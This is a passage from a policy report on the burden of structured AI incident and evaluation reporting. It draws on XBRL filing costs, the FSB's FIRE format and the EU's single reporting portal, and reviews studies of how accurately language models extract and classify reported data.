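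Readers may learn little from an independent score if the evaluation settings are not reported. For example, GPT-5 has conflicting scores on MATH-500, and without the settings nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the prompt, the grading or a copying error.

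## What structured reporting costs those who must do it

More detailed records would take up developers' time and might expose them to lawsuits. The best data on what a compulsory format costs come from US financial reporting, where companies have paid to tag their accounts in XBRL since 2009.

### What small companies pay for XBRL

Many small companies hire a filing agent, a firm that tags and submits their accounts. XBRL US and the AICPA, an accountants' professional body, have twice collected these agents' prices. XBRL US (2014) reported on 14 agents whose 1,299 clients made up 32% of small listed companies. Of these clients, 69% paid $10,000 or less a year, and none paid more than $50,000.

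AICPA's *XBRL Cost Study reveals lower than expected filing costs* (2018) reports what 13 filing agents charged 1,032 small companies in 2017. The average price had fallen by 45%, from $10,000 to $5,476 a year. The median had fallen further, from $8,000 to $2,500, according to CPA Practice Advisor, although one company paid $51,500. Companies with high bills usually had complicated accounts or made last-minute changes.

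Both sponsors have an interest in low figures, and both concluded that XBRL's benefits exceed its costs, although a price survey cannot establish this. The prices are probably sound because they came from the agents rather than from clients' memories. But the surveys left out companies that tag their own accounts, and some of the fall in price could be due to a change in which agents took part.

The fees also exclude the client's own time. XBRL US (2025) surveyed 26 companies and estimated an average of 22 hours per filing, less than half the SEC's estimate of 53. Companies that outsourced the work completely still spent about 12 hours per filing, if each answer is taken as the midpoint of its range. At $250 an hour, the rate the SEC used in 2009, four filings a year would take about $12,000 of staff time, several times the median fee. This figure is very rough, because only about ten companies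 were in this group and they may have been larger than the agents' clients, but staff time may well cost more than the agent.

### How good was the forecast?

The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) estimated the costs before the mandate began. The SEC had sent a questionnaire to 35 companies that were already trying out XBRL, and 22 replied. More than 88% of those that replied were large companies, compared with 15% of the companies the rule would cover.

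| Figure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SEC forecast, 2009 | First filing, including staff time | $40,510; upper bound $82,220 |
| SEC forecast, 2009 | Each later filing, once footnotes need detailed tags | $21,075 |
| Agents' prices, 2014 | One year's fees for a small company | Median $8,000 |
| Agents' prices, 2017 | One year's fees for a small company | Median $2,500 |

The forecast includes staff time, so it can't be compared directly with the fees. The SEC's estimate for software and outside services alone, $6,140 per filing or $24,560 a year, is a fairer comparison. Small companies paid less than a quarter of that annual figure on average in 2017. The SEC had also noted that one provider charged a flat $1,995 per report. Four reports at that price cost $7,980, almost exactly the median five years later, so this one advertised price was a better predictor of small companies'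 fees than the questionnaire was.

The volunteers needed 85% less time to tag their main financial statements on the second attempt. Anyone forecasting the burden of AI reporting should therefore estimate the first report separately from later ones, and be cautious about generalizing from a few large volunteers.

Most of the work in structured reporting is deciding which category each piece of information belongs in. The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) states that matching a company's disclosures to the taxonomy takes up the "overwhelming majority" of preparation time and cost, and that software largely creates the file. An AI developer reporting an incident would likewise spend little time producing a JSON file and much more deciding which category of harm applies.

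XBRL is also cheap partly because the SEC does not require auditors to check the tags. Some investors and accountants have asked for such checks, but one commenter on the 2018 rule replied that choosing a tag is too subjective to audit. An AI format that required independent checks would cost more than the XBRL surveys suggest, but the reports should contain fewer errors.

### The Financial Data Transparency Act

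The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 requires US financial regulators to adopt common data standards. Nine agencies issued a joint rule in June 2026. The rule specifies shared identifiers for companies and financial products, machine-readable schemas and non-proprietary file formats (RegAlert, 2026).

The rule took effect on 1 October 2026 but has not yet changed what anyone must file. The SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) explains that each agency must first take further action, usually by writing its own rules for particular reports. The proposal drew more than 150 comments from financial firms, trade associations, standards bodies and others, according to Mayer Brown's *US Regulators Finalize Data Standards to Implement the Financial Data Transparency Act* (2026).

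Supporters such as XBRL US argue that common standards will reduce spending on software and computer support, since agencies now maintain separate systems. But in 2018, some opponents of the SEC's tagging rules wanted small companies exempted because of the cost and because they thought few people used the data. Neither side can reliably estimate the cost of the Act yet, because it depends on which reports each agency chooses to cover. The cost may be modest for companies that file with the SEC, which says that 43 of 55 disclosure forms already require some machine-readable data (SEC, 2026).

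The SEC has proposed making tags for executive pay optional for all but the largest companies, with comments due by 19 January 2027 (XBRL US, 2026).

### One incident, many financial regulators

An international bank that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to authorities in several countries, each with its own form. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, designed a common format for such cases. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) covers all kinds of operational incidents, including computer failures and cyberattacks. Its 87 items cover who is reporting to whom, what happened, the effects, the causes and the lessons.

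A firm reports an incident in stages. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, an unofficial guide, counts 19 essential items in the initial report, 33 in the intermediate one and 48 in the final one. The other 39 items are optional, so each authority decides whether to require them. To align fully with FIRE, an authority must include every essential item, use FIRE's lists of values and add no items of its own.

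FIRE's data model separates the meaning of each item from the format in which a firm sends it. A data dictionary defines the items, and validation rules check whether the answers are consistent. The FSB supplies an XBRL version as an example, but an authority could use another format without changing the definitions. Authorities with different computer systems could therefore still collect comparable reports.

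The FSB developed the format with financial firms over 18 months. According to the FSB's consultation draft, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2024), tests of the format were meant to find out whether the fields suited different types of incident and to send sanitised XBRL reports through the whole sequence from first notice to final report.

The FSB's draft had 99 items, 51 of them optional. After 16 consultation responses, the FSB made changes to address concerns about confidentiality and legal liability, and reduced the number of items (FSB, 2025). The net reduction was entirely in optional items, and the number of essential items stayed at 48.

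GFMA's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*, a response from a trade association for financial firms, had asked for deeper cuts. It supported a common format but argued that partial adoption could raise costs, because firms would have to keep old procedures for some countries and build new ones for others. It also complained that the consultation did not estimate the cost of adoption. The FSB dropped a scale for legal and regulatory impact that GFMA had criticised, but kept a scale for damage to reputation and a field for when the firm expects to resolve the incident.

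No authority has to adopt FIRE. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review experience with it. The FCA, a UK financial regulator, bases the definitions of incident status in its reporting template on FIRE. Firms can send one report to several UK authorities. FIRE does not set common deadlines or decide which incidents firms must report, so a bank still needs staff who know each country's rules.

### The EU's single entry point

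In its general Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act, the European Commission has proposed a single portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents under several EU laws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the portal (Alston & Bird, 2026). Taylor Wessing sums up the aim as "report once, share many" and lists the laws involved, which cover network security, personal data, finance, critical infrastructure, electronic identification and connected products.

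The saving may be smaller than the slogan suggests. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that, under the network security law, only the place where firms send their reports would change, while the triggers, deadlines and required content would stay the same. Firms would still have to work out which laws applied and what each one required.

The portal is not yet law. In October 2026 the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the bill, according to BILL's legislative tracker, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden had circulated a joint paper on the portal in March 2026 (Council of the EU, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, 2026).

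Taylor Wessing's list of laws covered by the portal does not include the AI Act. If thieves stole a model's weights together with customers' personal data, the developer could report the data breach through the portal but would have to send its AI incident report to the AI Office separately.

### Gathering, formatting and exposure

XBRL US and the AICPA surveyed filing fees, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI developers' reporting costs. Most of the reporting duties are new, and some have produced few reports or none. The XBRL figures are only a partial guide to AI reporting costs, because companies already had to prepare and publish the accounts they tagged. An AI incident report has two further costs.

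| Cost | In the SiftHire case | Likely effect of a common format |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Searching logs, testing the update, asking the retailer whom it rejected | Small |
| Formatting them | Choosing a type of harm, entering codes, sending the report | Large saving if several authorities accept it |
| Exposing them | Rivals learn how the ranking works; applicants' lawyers obtain the report | Possibly a higher cost, because the reports are easier to search |

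Whether a common format saves a developer time overall depends on how many incidents it has to report. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends 60 hours investigating an incident and 10 hours on each of three authorities' forms, or 90 hours in all. With a common format, it might spend 60 hours on the investigation, 10 on one record and 1 on each of the other two submissions, or 72 hours in all. If the software and training took 100 hours to set up, saving 18 hours per incident would make up for that time only with the sixth incident. Under thresholds as high as California's, a developer might never have six incidents to report.

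Automation is easier to justify for test results. A developer that runs 500 tests a month and saves five minutes on each would recover the same 100 hours in less than three months.

The legal and security risks of reporting are harder to measure, but they seem to worry firms a good deal. GFMA objected to a FIRE field on public reaction because plaintiffs could use a firm's answer against it. It also warned that courts could order firms to disclose what they had told regulators about possible breaches of the law. A third objection was that a list of the vulnerabilities attackers had exploited would be useful to other attackers.

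Some of these fears are reasons to improve the fields, not to require fewer reports. GFMA itself suggested replacing the question about public reaction with one about whether customer complaints had risen, which a firm can answer from its own records. On an AI incident form, developers could similarly report how many users they had notified instead of how much their reputation had suffered. But exposure can also be a purpose of reporting. If a report helps rejected applicants prove that a tool discriminated against them, the legal bill is a cost to the tool's maker but not necessarily to society.

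For evaluation results, the main complaint is duplicated work. For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations about AI evaluation from 52 papers, more than any tester could follow for every run. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff from nine organisations, partly to find out which items were essential to readers and where existing documentation caused difficulty. They argue that new forms make developers repeat what they have already written in model cards. To avoid adding to this work, Evaluation Cards leave out decisions that testers seldom publish, such as the results of pilot runs. The cards therefore take less work to produce, but readers cannot tell from them whether a tester changed the plan after a disappointing pilot.

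### Four ways to reduce the burden

Lawmakers often exempt small companies. The argument for doing so is that a small firm must spread the fixed costs of software and training over fewer reports. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 changes to the EU AI Act extend some exemptions for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones. A US House bill in 2018 would have exempted companies with revenue below $250 million from XBRL for at least three years.

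The objection to exempting small companies is that a company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its product can do. A firm with 20 employees could sell SiftHire to hundreds of retailers. Exemptions also leave gaps in the data. The SEC refused to exempt small companies from Inline XBRL partly because users would then have had to support two formats indefinitely.

Giving small firms a later start avoids the permanent gap in the data that an exemption would leave. In a Japanese XBRL trial that the SEC cites, a quarter of the smallest companies missed the deadline for their first filing, compared with 5% of the largest. Extra time would let small firms learn from others and perhaps buy cheaper services, as US companies could by 2017. For AI, it would make more sense to base an exemption on the number of people a system affects than on revenue, although a regulator would need usage figures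 to apply it.

Converters that read existing logs are less useful for incidents than for evaluation records, because no log records whether a person suffered discrimination. A converter can also repeat one mistake in thousands of records, for example by entering missing scores as zeros. A regulator that supplies a converter should publish the converter's rules and check samples of its output against the original logs. Developers would still have to pay for the judgements that software cannot make, which seem to be the expensive part.

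Partial first reports let a company warn the authorities before it has finished investigating. FIRE's 19 initial items are a reasonable model, and the EU AI Act also allows incomplete first reports. But three reports can take more work than one, and GFMA argues that early estimates distract the people trying to contain the incident. A guess may also look like deception if a lawyer later compares it with the final figure. An initial form should require only facts the company already has and set a date for the next report so that the gaps don't become permanent.

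AI developers would save the most formatting work by reusing one record for several reporting duties, because the same staff must describe the same event to several authorities. Multiple reporting systems don't cause this duplication when each serves a different group. The US aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

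Firms can reuse a report only if authorities resist adding their own fields. GFMA wanted FIRE to set the most that authorities could require, because otherwise firms would have to fill in both the common form and a local supplement. But authorities have reason to add fields, because they enforce different laws. New York wants to know whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and an EU authority needs the registration number of a high-risk system. A shared core with short, separate supplements would meet both needs if the core holds facts such as dates and system identifiers and each authority applies its own legal categories.

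A shared record also carries a risk for the company, because information it gives to one agency for one purpose may reach another with greater powers to punish it. Companies might respond by including as little detail in every report as the law allows. To prevent this, the agencies could agree in advance which of them will receive each field, and keep reports from confidential near-miss programmes out of the exchange.

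## Can language models make structured formats unnecessary?

Reporters would save most of their formatting work if they could write an ordinary account of an incident and let a language model fill in the fields. Old reports would also become as easy to search as new ones. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) similarly argues that models can combine prose, tables and context to recover values from company accounts, which every company lays out differently.

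A current model given the prose account of the SiftHire case would probably get the dates and the 212 rejected applicants right. But it might misread the account and record that all 212 lost wages, rather than many of them, or invent a software version that isn't in the account. It also could not work out how many people lost wages, because nobody recorded the number.

### Reading figures from company accounts

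Farr, Johnson, Markelevich and Montecinos had a general-purpose model look up 26 accounting figures in a random sample of 5,000 US annual reports and checked its answers against historical data. Lugo reports in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* that the error rate was 18.24% when the model worked from plain text, 15.75% from web pages and 9.19% from XBRL. The model invented figures less than 2% of the time. More often it took a real figure from the wrong line or missed a note that amounts were in thousands or millions.

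Markelevich (2025), writing on the XBRL US website, reports that scale errors affected 8.16% of answers from text but only 0.11% of those from XBRL, which stores full amounts. Tags helped most with footnotes, where the error rate fell from 29.19% to 7.37%.

These results suggest that models find text harder to read than tags. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, show that the main difficulty is finding the right passage. They put 432 questions about annual reports to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus. An answer counted only if it had the right value and unit and cited evidence for every figure it used. Each model answered the same questions from different versions of the evidence, including these:

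| What the model received | Correct answers with full evidence |
|---|---|
| Web page passages that a keyword search selected | 47.2% |
| Passages from a search that kept table rows intact | 58.8% |
| All of the report's XBRL facts | 94.2% |
| Only the necessary facts, as text | 99.5% |
| Only the necessary facts, in XBRL | 99.6% |

When the models had the necessary facts, tags made almost no difference. Adding about 1,700 words of irrelevant material from the same report did no harm either. But the keyword search missed at least one necessary fact for 17.6% of the questions.

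This is good news for extracting data from incident reports, because most are short enough for a model to read in full. A system card of several hundred pages is more like an annual report. But the 99.5% is a best case, since the text in that test was about 14 words of labelled facts, not a narrative.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on a more realistic task. For each question, a model received three pages of a US filing and had to quote the line that contained the figure. The answer key for the 1,000 questions came from the companies' own XBRL tags. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly on its first attempt, and the worst answered 17.1%. Across all ten models, accuracy was 79.2% for current figures in the main financial statements but 41.4% for numbers in prose, where most numbers in an incident report appear.

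The quotations did not expose every mistake. When asked about Bank of America's derivatives, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line but took −2,874 from the wrong column instead of 3,145. Errors of scale or unit made up 57% of the wrong values that passed every automatic check, and figures from the wrong period or column made up another 30%. Giving the models a second try after a failed check raised accuracy slightly but never reduced the number of wrong values that passed. On the second try, some models kept their wrong number and quoted a line that contained it.

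Nandula also measured how often models make up answers, using 125 questions whose answers were not on the pages. The ten models gave 73 made-up figures that passed every check, about 6% of their 1,250 answers. One model correctly replied "not found" to all 125 but got only 42.3% of the answerable questions right, so a model that rarely makes up answers may still often misread the pages.

Larger models also rank differently on accuracy than on how often they invent information. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports, using reference answers written by people. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented information least often, at 0.08%, but ranked thirteenth in accuracy. Mistral 3 did so most often, at 13.0%, compared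 with about 2.8% for human annotators.

The comparison with people favors the models, because the models' accuracy scores exclude questions where the search failed to find the right passage. Opus 4.6 also graded most of the answers, apparently including its own.

None of these studies tested Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, so the error rates they report are probably higher than those of the best models in late 2026. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested both on professional spreadsheet tasks that are much harder than copying a figure. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 30.3% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 38.3%, which is 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A gain of that size suggests that misreading will continue to fall.

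### Classifying incidents

Two public trackers already rely on models to classify AI incidents. At the OECD, GPT-4o mini discards irrelevant news events, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. o3-mini then fills in the type of harm, severity, country and other fields from up to three articles. The OECD's description gives no error rate against human coders. All three models are now well behind the best available.

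MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database. According to its page *How is AI harming us?*, MIT had only spot-checked the results until recently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents, using five taxonomies. The reviewers coded the incidents separately and then agreed on reference answers.

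On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with those answers at least as often as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The risk levels in the EU AI Act were harder, and four models did worse than chance on them. After MIT clarified its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies.

The reviewers' agreement with one another was not high. On severity it was only 0.31, measured by a form of kappa that gives partial credit for close answers. The test also favored the models, because it compared them with a consensus but compared each reviewer with another individual. MIT had improved its instructions by studying mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the gain may not carry over to new ones. MIT tells users that the tracker's agreement with experts is comparable to agreement between two experts, but ten incidents are too few to establish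 this for the whole database. MIT plans a larger study.

Two other tests gave similar results:

- *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to record who responded to 1,060 incidents, and how. On 200 incidents that people had also coded, the model was right about 87% of the actions and 79% of the people or organisations responsible.
- In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers checked a model's harm labels for 60 Reddit posts. They eventually judged 89.2% of the labels correct, but their separate verdicts had agreed on only 71.7% of the posts.

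When people disagree this much, some of a model's "errors" are defensible readings of a vague category, so a better model will not remove them.

Models can also give different answers on repeated runs. In MIT's test, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69%, so a database that reran its classifier could change many labels without receiving new reports. One precaution is to use several models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models classify 6,639 incidents and marked those on which they could not agree. A regulator could send such cases to human coders, though this would miss any mistakes that all three models share.

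### Writing the documentation

Models can also write documents that developers have neglected. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that supplies benchmark descriptions to Evaluation Cards. The system fills in a card with fixed sections, using a catalogue of benchmarks, Hugging Face and the benchmark's research paper.

The system then checks the card for factual consistency. It splits the text into single statements, finds the relevant source passages and gives each statement a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the sources support the statement, near 0 that they contradict it, and around 0.5 that they do neither. Low-scoring statements go back to a model or a person for correction.

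This should catch many invented claims, but Hofmann and colleagues do not report how many errors remain or which model wrote the cards. They also note that a supported statement can mislead. If a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions in Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese would pass the check. Reuel and colleagues display the cards unaltered, so any such error reaches their readers.

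An earlier system, CardGen, wrote model cards from repositories and papers. *MetaGAI* (2026), which introduces a larger test of such systems, reports that CardGen made documentation more complete. CardGen could add only information that the developer had already published elsewhere.

### Facts that nobody recorded

A better model is less likely to misread facts in a report or invent missing ones, but it cannot recover facts the report leaves out. Suppose two retailers submit identical accounts saying that "many" rejected applicants lost wages, when the true numbers are 40 and 190. A model has no basis for giving different numbers, so the best it can do is answer "unknown", which leaves the field empty.

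*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) shows how often this happens in news-based data. Of 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor, 112 (8.4%) had too little information for the researchers to assign one of the two harm categories they wanted. The share in the original sources is probably higher, because the researchers included only reports that seemed detailed enough to code.

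Numbers are even harder to recover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked how many conversations in 2025 involved a chatbot that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their software found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The range is apparently so wide because a few entries described large groups of users without an exact count. Most published evaluation results also omit test settings, and no model can deduce a setting such as temperature from a score.

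A language model could prompt the reporter for missing details. If a retailer writes that many applicants lost wages, the model could prompt for the number before accepting the report. This might work better than a form, because the reporter would see only relevant questions. But someone must first decide which facts the model should collect and how to define them, and that list is a schema even if the reporter never sees it.

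### The same models make forms cheaper

If models can fill in fields for a reader, they can also do it for the company that files the report, which weakens the objection that structured reporting costs too much. The company's model can also look in the logs for a software version that an outsider's model would have to mark as unknown.

Most of the work in XBRL is choosing the right category, and older models were poor at it. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on US annual reports, using the reports' existing tags as the answer key. DeepSeek-V3 was best at finding figures and identifying their type, scoring 0.69 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong answers. But when it had to choose from a taxonomy of 17,688 tags, it was right only 19% of the time. This was partly because a search step put the right tag on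 the model's shortlist only about a third of the time, but accuracy rose to just 21% when that problem was removed.

*XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a specially trained model to propose tags and ChatGPT-3.5 to choose between them, so it does not show what current models can do either. An AI incident form should be easier in any case, since the OECD's list has only seven types of harm and "other".

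Language models also benefit from structured data. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about companies, takes its figures from XBRL and searches the text of filings only for narrative information. XBRL US (2026), which has an interest in promoting the format, reports that the latest commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use XBRL tags when prompted to.

Tags also make models easier to test. Nandula could check ten models on 1,000 questions because companies had already tagged the answers. Incident reports have no tagged answers to check against, so MIT had to rely on two people and ten incidents.

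### Who answers for the value?

Whoever files the European Commission's draft form vouches for its contents, so a company that lets a language model fill it in should be as responsible for those contents as if an employee had typed every value.

Responsibility is less clear when the reader's model fills in the fields. The OECD warns that it does not verify the third-party information in its monitor, but its own models, not the newspapers, assign the severity labels. If a regulator's model labelled the SiftHire case a "serious incident", the provider could reply that it had never called it one. Du and Tang argue that anyone who processes disclosures for others has a duty to show where each value came from, because one mistake can spread to many users.

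A regulator could meet that duty by storing the source passage and the model's version with each value, then asking the provider to confirm or correct the record. Confirming a record takes less time than filling in a form and leaves the provider answerable for the result. But the provider's staff would have to check that the passage supports the value, because a genuine quotation can contain the right number and the model can still misread what it counts, for example by wrongly entering 212 as the number of people who lost wages.
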